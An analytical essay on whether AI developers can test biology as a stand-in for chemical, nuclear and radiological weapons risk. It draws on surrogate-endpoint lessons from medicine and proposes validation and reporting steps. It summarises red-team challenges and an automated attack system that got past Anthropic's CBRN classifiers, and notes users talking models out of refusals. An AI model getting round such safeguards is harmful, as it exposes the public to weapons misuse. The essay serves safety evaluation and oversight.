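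Developers could show when a second domain crosses the threshold, with little extra work, by publishing a verdict for each domain next to the category label. The verdict could be "crossed", "not ruled out", "ruled out" or "not tested". Readers would then see chemistry change from "ruled out" to "not ruled out" even if the category had been High for a year. The "not tested" entries would be just as useful, because a single category label doesn't distinguish untested domains from tested ones.

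### Do the safeguards cover the whole category?

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the threshold behind the decision covered all four CBRN domains, but the classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote, which added that it was considering expanding them to some other CBRN threats. Its public announcement described the classifiers' training examples as "CBRN-related". That is accurate, since biological weapons are one of the four kinds, but a reader could easily think the classifiers protected against all four.

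The company tested mainly biology and built its strongest new safeguard for biology, but the label also covered chemistry. Anyone who relied on the label would have expected a biology trigger to bring the same protection in chemistry.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought this was enough. Its policy required it to make models robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that protection was weaker against other paths to CBRN weapons and against threats where a little guidance is enough. It judged both less likely than the threats it had focused on, though with some uncertainty.

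This is a reasonable way to set priorities. Every classifier blocks some legitimate work, and a company that waited to cover every path equally well would have launched its biology safeguards later. But a biology result that triggers safeguards for the whole category protects people from chemical misuse only if someone has built the chemical safeguards. If nobody has, people are unprotected when a model crosses the chemistry threshold, even though the category's alarm sounded on time.

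Opus 4 still had Anthropic's baseline safeguards in the other domains. The company's usage policy prohibits all CBRN weapons work, and it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, including those about chemical weapons. But Anthropic introduced classifiers because users could talk models out of their refusals too easily.

### Chemistry as evidence for biology

The evidence for the ASL-3 classifiers included chemistry as a stand-in for another risk domain. Anthropic had held a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by earlier classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cited this as evidence that its method makes such attacks much harder.

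The challenge is better evidence for the method, which was similar for both sets of classifiers, than for the released product, as Anthropic pointed out. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to interfere less with harmless requests. Anthropic had also found that answers to some questions are easier to extract than others. The challenge therefore can't show how well the released classifiers protected against biological questions, and it is even weaker evidence of how they would handle chemical questions, which were outside the classifiers' scope.

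Anthropic has since extended its protection for chemistry. Opus 5 has chemical blocks, and the biology safeguards on Fable 5 restrict toxicology and molecular design, which both overlap with chemistry. A broad enough biology classifier will therefore catch some dangerous chemistry.

This kind of overlap is unreliable because a developer can remove it without noticing. When Anthropic narrowed the Fable 5 classifier in August to let more harmless questions through, it verified that the new version still generally responded to harmful and dual-use biology, but it did not mention a similar check for chemistry. If the old version was stopping some chemistry questions by accident, only a chemistry test would show whether the new one still does.

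Restricted questions to Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology, so it is a sensible fallback for a question about virology. The added safety is harder to judge for a question about toxic chemicals, because Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming of Opus 5. Opus 5's own blocks still apply, but the choice of fallback relies on a capability difference that Anthropic has shown mainly in biology.

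Tests of the safeguards have also remained focused on biological weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still describes the threshold as covering "chemical and/or biological weapons", but an October 2026 update reports that an automated attack system had outperformed human hackers against three generations of what the company calls its "biological weapons classifiers". The system and the hackers were given the same eight questions, and the system matched or beat the best human result on every question for every generation. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the human programme.

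This result makes the gap easier to close. Recruiting skilled people to attack a second set of safeguards is slow, but an automated system could presumably try a set of chemical questions within days. If the classifiers blocked these attempts equally well, Anthropic would have direct evidence that its safeguards cover both halves of the category.

Separate classifiers can be safer than one joint classifier when some users need exemptions. Anthropic lets vetted organisations use models without certain classifiers, and in February one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A researcher there may have good reasons to ask about viruses but not about chemical weapons. If one classifier covered both, an exemption would remove both protections unless the developer could limit the exemption by subject.

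### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic protects against nuclear misuse with a different classifier, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025, three months after the launch of Opus 4. The classifier came from direct study of nuclear risk, not from the biology trigger. Government staff spent a year probing Claude models for nuclear risks, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use without seeing classified information.

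In a test on hundreds of artificial conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations were harder to classify. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic therefore checks each conversation separately and then combines the results. This prevents one concerning conversation from being averaged out and still removes many false alarms.

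Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic", whereas the biological classifiers are meant to block dangerous answers before the user sees them. Monitoring a sample is more likely to catch persistent attackers than brief ones. If the classifier checked a random 10% of conversations and caught 94.8% of the concerning ones, it would have a 9.5% chance of flagging any one concerning conversation but a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 30. The real percentage isn't public, and an attacker who had found wording that fools the classifier could use it every time. Even when the monitoring works, it may alert Anthropic only after the user has the answer.

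The case for assuming coverage is weakest for radiological weapons. The biological classifiers didn't initially include them, and Anthropic built the nuclear classifier around signs of nuclear weapons development. Its February report has no category for radiological risk, so no assessment in it would show a need for more protection. A nuclear weapons classifier might detect some radiological requests, much as a biology classifier detects some chemistry, but that would need to be tested separately.

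Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. If an Anthropic model had the same profile, the biology tests wouldn't reveal that uplift. If the model were already under ASL-3, a biology trigger would also bring no new safeguards.

For chemistry, OpenAI's framework handles this problem better in principle, because a High rating based on biology is supposed to bring chemical safeguards too. But those safeguards can be relied on only if they have been tested. A developer that uses biology to decide when safeguards are necessary can still use chemical questions to check whether the safeguards work, without measuring how much the model would help an attacker.

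## How could a stand-in be validated, and what would it cost to test every domain?

Medical researchers have long argued about when they can safely rely on a surrogate endpoint, a result measured in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it appears sooner or costs less to measure. A cancer trial, for instance, might record how soon the disease gets worse instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A developer that uses a model's biology score to judge its chemistry risk is making a similar substitution, so medicine's experience is a useful guide to what the developer would have to show first.

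### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with three drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers then randomly gave each of these patients either the active drug or a placebo.

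For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of 10 months were:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Died from irregular heartbeat or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to the research digest NEJM Journal Watch.

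Every patient in the comparison had previously had fewer extra heartbeats on a drug, yet the drugs made death about two and a half times as likely. Extra heartbeats do predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that anything that reduced them would also reduce deaths.

### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. In symbols:

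P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. Encainide and flecainide failed this standard because they raised the risk of death in a way that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

Prentice emphasised that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments a trial compares. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which work differently. Smoking history might stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer.

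Researchers rarely apply the criterion literally. A trial that finds no difference between treatments after accounting for the surrogate doesn't prove there is none. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) suggested that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

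### Patients and treatments

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) replaced the yes-or-no criterion with two measurements. The individual-level association shows whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. The trial-level association shows whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. A surrogate counts as valid only if both associations are strong.

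They tried the method on two diseases. The figures are shares of variation explained, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Surrogate and true outcome | Individual level | Trial level |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer: time until the disease progresses, for survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Age-related eye disease: change in sight at six months, for change at one year | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Buyse and colleagues accepted the first surrogate and rejected the second. The cancer data came from 1,194 patients but only four trials, too few to estimate a trial-level association, so they counted individual treatment centres as small trials, which gave them 50 units. All 50 compared the same two drug combinations, so even this strong result came from a single pair of treatments. They call applying such a relationship to a new treatment a "leap of faith", which has to rest mainly on biological reasoning.

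In AI testing, models correspond to patients and changes in training correspond to treatments. A correlation between biology and chemistry scores across many models resembles the individual-level association, since it shows that models good at one subject tend to be good at the other. A framework requires evidence closer to the trial-level association, because developers apply the framework to models they have just changed. They need to know whether a change in training that raises or lowers the biology score has a matching effect on the chemistry score.

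Applied to AI models, Prentice's criterion requires that once we know a model's biology score, knowing how the developer trained it should not help us predict its chemistry score any better. Das and Roy's unlearning experiment clearly violates this criterion, since it cut biology scores sharply but barely changed chemistry scores.

Even a perfect correlation between two domains wouldn't be enough to validate one as a stand-in for the other. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates this with two groups of patients whose results lie on different straight lines. The same can happen with models. Suppose that chemistry scores are always 0.9 times biology scores in ordinary models and 1.5 times biology scores in models with extra chemistry training. The correlation is perfect within each group. But if a developer replaces an ordinary model that scores 50 in biology with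 a chemistry-trained one that scores 40, the chemistry score rises from 45 to 60, and a developer relying on the biology test would wrongly conclude that the chemistry risk had fallen.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

A good medical surrogate is usually a step on the way to the outcome, as tumour growth is a step towards death from cancer. A high biology score does not lead to a high chemistry score in this way, since both result from the same training. Using one to judge the other is more like judging a drug's effect on the liver by its effect on the kidneys. The two scores may well be correlated, but there is less reason to expect this than if one led to the other.

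Medicine also has far more data. CAST randomly assigned nearly 1,500 patients to one of two drugs or placebo. A developer may have a dozen relevant models, many of them descended from one another, and it chose their training for commercial reasons. But a developer can copy a model, change the training of one copy, and compare the two, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

The outcomes also differ, because death is unambiguous, while a chemistry test only indirectly measures how much a model would help an attacker. Comparing biology tests with chemistry tests can show that one predicts the other, but not that either predicts real harm.

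The biggest difference between cancer research and AI testing here is time. Cancer researchers use surrogates partly because survival data can take years to collect. A developer can test a model on chemistry questions in the same week as biology questions, so it has a much weaker excuse for not measuring each domain directly.

### A validation procedure

A developer that still wants to use a stand-in could validate it in six steps:

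1. Write down the claim before testing. It should name the two domains, their thresholds, the expected order of crossing and the kinds of models it covers, as well as the results that would refute it. The Frontier Model Forum describes how recording a plan in advance makes it harder to adjust the criteria afterwards. It also cautions that evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only when they run it. A developer can deal with this by publishing any later changes with its reasons.
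2. Test every domain on a varied set of models, using the same kind of test in each domain and versions that don't refuse to answer. The set should include pairs that differ in one respect, such as size, general training data or reasoning training, because these show whether changes in one score match changes in the other.
3. Estimate the miss rate, which is the share of models cleared by the stand-in that have already crossed the threshold in the untested domain.
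4. Set the stand-in's alarm line low enough to allow for prediction errors, the wait until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards.
5. Keep testing the other domain on some later models, and compare the results with the predictions. Residuals that grow in one direction are an early sign that the relationship is changing.
6. Name the events that void the validation. After one of them, the developer must test the other domain directly until it has enough evidence for a new claim.

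A stand-in's validation should become void when developers add a new data filter, train the model specifically on one of the fields, give it a scientific tool that helps one field more than the other, or change the tests or thresholds. It should also become void when the stand-in's scores reach their ceiling or the model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such an ability may need its own assessment even if the model does worse on older benchmarks.

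Medicine has a close parallel in using a surrogate established for one class of drug to judge a new class. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* calls this "particularly hazardous". Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events. Combined hormone therapy also lowers cholesterol, but a large trial found that it increased the rate of these events.

People can also generalize too far from a failure. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly, to kinds of heart disease that the trial hadn't studied. Likewise, if a biology filter breaks the link between biology and chemistry in one model, the link may still hold in models without the filter.

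### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 70 in both biology and chemistry. It claims that any model without a filter or special training in either field will cross the biology threshold first. It tests 12 such models, and all of them score below 70 in both fields. Chemistry scores are on average 6 points below biology scores, and the standard deviation of this gap is 4 points.

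Finding no misses in 12 independent models is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)¹², which is 5% when m is 22%. To lower the limit on the miss rate to 5% by counting alone, the developer would need 59 models without a miss.

The scores contain more information than the count. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the developer can be 95% confident that the next model's chemistry score will be at most 7.5 points above its prediction. This margin accounts for the average and spread being estimated from only 12 models. A model with biology score B has a predicted chemistry score of B − 6, so its highest plausible chemistry score is B − 6 + 7.5, or B + 1.5.

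The developer also has to allow for progress. Suppose chemistry scores could rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to prepare. Under the earlier condition for a clearance:

B + 1.5 + 3 × (3 + 2) < 70

B must therefore be below 53.5. A model that scores 60 in biology is 10 points below the biology threshold, but that is too close for this developer to clear it in chemistry. If the safeguards were ready in advance, the limit on B could rise to 59.5.

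Validating the stand-in on more models would raise the line only slightly. With four models instead of 12 and the same average gap and spread, the margin would be 10.5 points and the line would be 50.5. The other eight models raise the line by 3 points, or one month of progress at the fastest rate. Their greater benefit is that they can cover more kinds of change in training.

After the validation, the developer checks chemistry on every third model:

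| Model | Biology | Predicted chemistry | Upper limit | Measured chemistry | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 48 | 42 | 49.5 | 44 | 2 |
| 18th | 50 | 44 | 51.5 | 49 | 5 |
| 21st | 52 | 46 | 53.5 | 57 | 11 |

All three biology scores are below the alarm line, so a developer relying on the stand-in alone would have cleared all three models. The 21st model's chemistry score is above the upper limit, so the validation no longer holds. That score is 13 points below the chemistry threshold. If scores rise 3 points a month, the developer has just over four months to prepare safeguards that take two months. It could have acted sooner, because the residual had already grown by the 18th model.

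### When validation costs more than it saves

The developer in the example ran 12 chemistry tests to validate the stand-in. It then skipped two chemistry tests for every one it ran, so it would have needed 18 more models to skip as many tests as it had run for validation. The relationship stopped holding after nine models, when the developer had skipped six tests.

Real developers would often do worse, because they change their data, training and tools so often that a change might void the validation within a few releases. Developers therefore seldom have a good reason to use a stand-in when the tests are question sets, which are cheap enough to run in every domain on every important model.

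Skipping an uplift trial would save a great deal, but no developer could afford to run a dozen in each of two domains to learn whether it is safe to skip the next one. Stand-ins are therefore hardest to validate for the tests where they would save the most.

### What a full trial costs

The four-domain trial by Gupta and colleagues gives a sense of the effort. They invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking each person's background by hand, they had 527 usable participants, about one for every 13 invitations. Everyone worked for six hours on the first day, and about a third returned for another four, which adds up to roughly 3,900 hours of participants' time. There was also a facilitator for every 5 to 15 people.

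The participants produced about 700 plans, and experts graded each one four to six times. The 67 experts did between 2,800 and 4,300 gradings in total, an average of at least 40 each. This work tested one model, and Amazon had to test it again after adding safeguards.

Covering four domains takes fewer than four times as many specialists as covering one. The 32 experts on terrorism and security generally worked across domains, and the radiological and nuclear parts largely shared their technical experts. Participants were harder to share, since most domains required their own coursework. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human graders limits how far such studies can scale. They suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check, but only after careful comparison with fully human grading.

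According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete comparisons based mainly on benchmarks within days, while tests of particular bottlenecks take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum describes simulations of a whole threat as "extremely resource intensive" and says that running one for every model may not be feasible, or even informative.

More money would not remove every obstacle to testing. A realistic test may be illegal or unsafe, so even the best simulations use harmless substitutes for some steps. The test material can also be dangerous. Someone who reads a good set of chemical weapons questions can learn which problems matter most to an attacker, and an uplift trial produces hundreds of attack plans that someone has to keep secure. Testing each additional domain adds to that risk. Experts are also scarce. Anthropic had only two chemistry specialists to rate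 Claude Mythos Preview.

### The case for keeping domains together

A developer with a fixed budget can detect smaller uplifts by testing one domain than by testing several. Suppose it can recruit 140 people for a trial and give half of them access to the model. If all of them work on biology, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 0.47 standard deviations. If the developer divides them equally among four domains, the uplift in each domain must be about 0.95 standard deviations for the trial there to have the same chance of detecting it. The four smaller trials might therefore miss a moderate uplift in every domain, including one in biology that the single large trial would probably have detected.

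This is a good reason to run one trial at a time, but not to run them all in biology, since a developer could run the next one in another domain. It also doesn't justify leaving chemistry without even a question set.

Separate verdicts are also less useful when domains share safeguards, because a test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. A chemistry test adds little once a biology result has triggered safeguards that actually cover chemistry. It still matters if the developer has cleared the model or if the model may be near a higher threshold.

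Unclear boundaries between domains are another reason to keep a joint category. A toxin from a living organism could reasonably count as either a biological or a chemical weapon. If the categories were separate, each team might leave toxins to the other, whereas a joint category ensures they are in scope. This benefit doesn't depend on sharing a test, so a developer can keep the joint category and still run tests in both fields.

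### Short tests in every domain

A short question set for each domain would be the simplest improvement. Its precision depends mostly on its length. For a model that answers about 60% of questions correctly, 100 questions give a score accurate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 questions to within about 5. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers running part of a benchmark first, then the rest if the early results are close to a level of concern. A developer could do the same in chemistry and reserve its experts for models that come close to that level.

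A short test is still a stand-in, but for a longer test in the same domain. Inferring the longer test's result from it is a much smaller step than inferring from biology to chemistry, though it can also fail. For example, instruction quality would have been a poor screen in the four-domain trial. The model reached the bar in every domain, so the screen would have been safe, but all four domains would still have needed the longer test.

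Occasional trials can help a developer choose a better threshold for its screening tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using trials to find what score on a narrower test corresponds to real help with a threat. It also suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk and applying the results to representative models. A developer that ran one trial every six months, each in a different domain, would cover all four in two years. That is slow compared with AI progress, so the screening tests would still have to catch sudden changes between trials. Several developers could cover the domains faster if they divided the trials and were willing to share the results.

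### Government partners

Short tests work less well for nuclear weapons because so much of the information is classified, but governments can do this part of the testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

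The partners then had to build a safeguard even though the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases, ran its classifier on them and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the classifier. Later, the classifier flagged the deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own testers sent without knowing it was running.

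This arrangement addresses secrecy better than any stand-in could, because the people who test the model know what a dangerous answer looks like. But 16 months passed between the first tests and the announcement of the classifier in August 2025, and developers can release several new models in that time. Outsiders also can't check the results, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA.

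Companies would need a government partner less for chemistry, where they already have some access to outside experts. A government partner could still help by keeping one secure set of chemical questions and running it on every developer's models. This would spare each company from writing its own hazardous questions and make the scores comparable.

### Reporting standards

Better reporting costs less than any new test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological benchmarks in their safety reports. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. According to Gupta and colleagues, the STREAM researchers found no model report that met all their criteria.

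Several items on the STREAM checklist correspond to parts of the validation procedure. A report should state:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer recorded this in advance;
- how well the developer expects models to perform in the near future;
- how much time evaluators had to interpret the results before release;
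- any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving an independent body, such as a government AI institute, any details that are too dangerous to publish, and including a statement from that body in the report. This would also suit a chemistry or nuclear test. The body could confirm that the test took place and say whether the model stayed below the agreed line, without revealing any questions.

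STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, and its checklist has no item on whether a developer tested both chemistry and biology. A developer could follow it perfectly while reporting only biology benchmarks. To fix this, the checklist would need one more item, on which domains in the category had no test of their own and what evidence supports the verdict on them. A developer with a validated stand-in could answer in a paragraph, while others would have to admit that they had not validated one.
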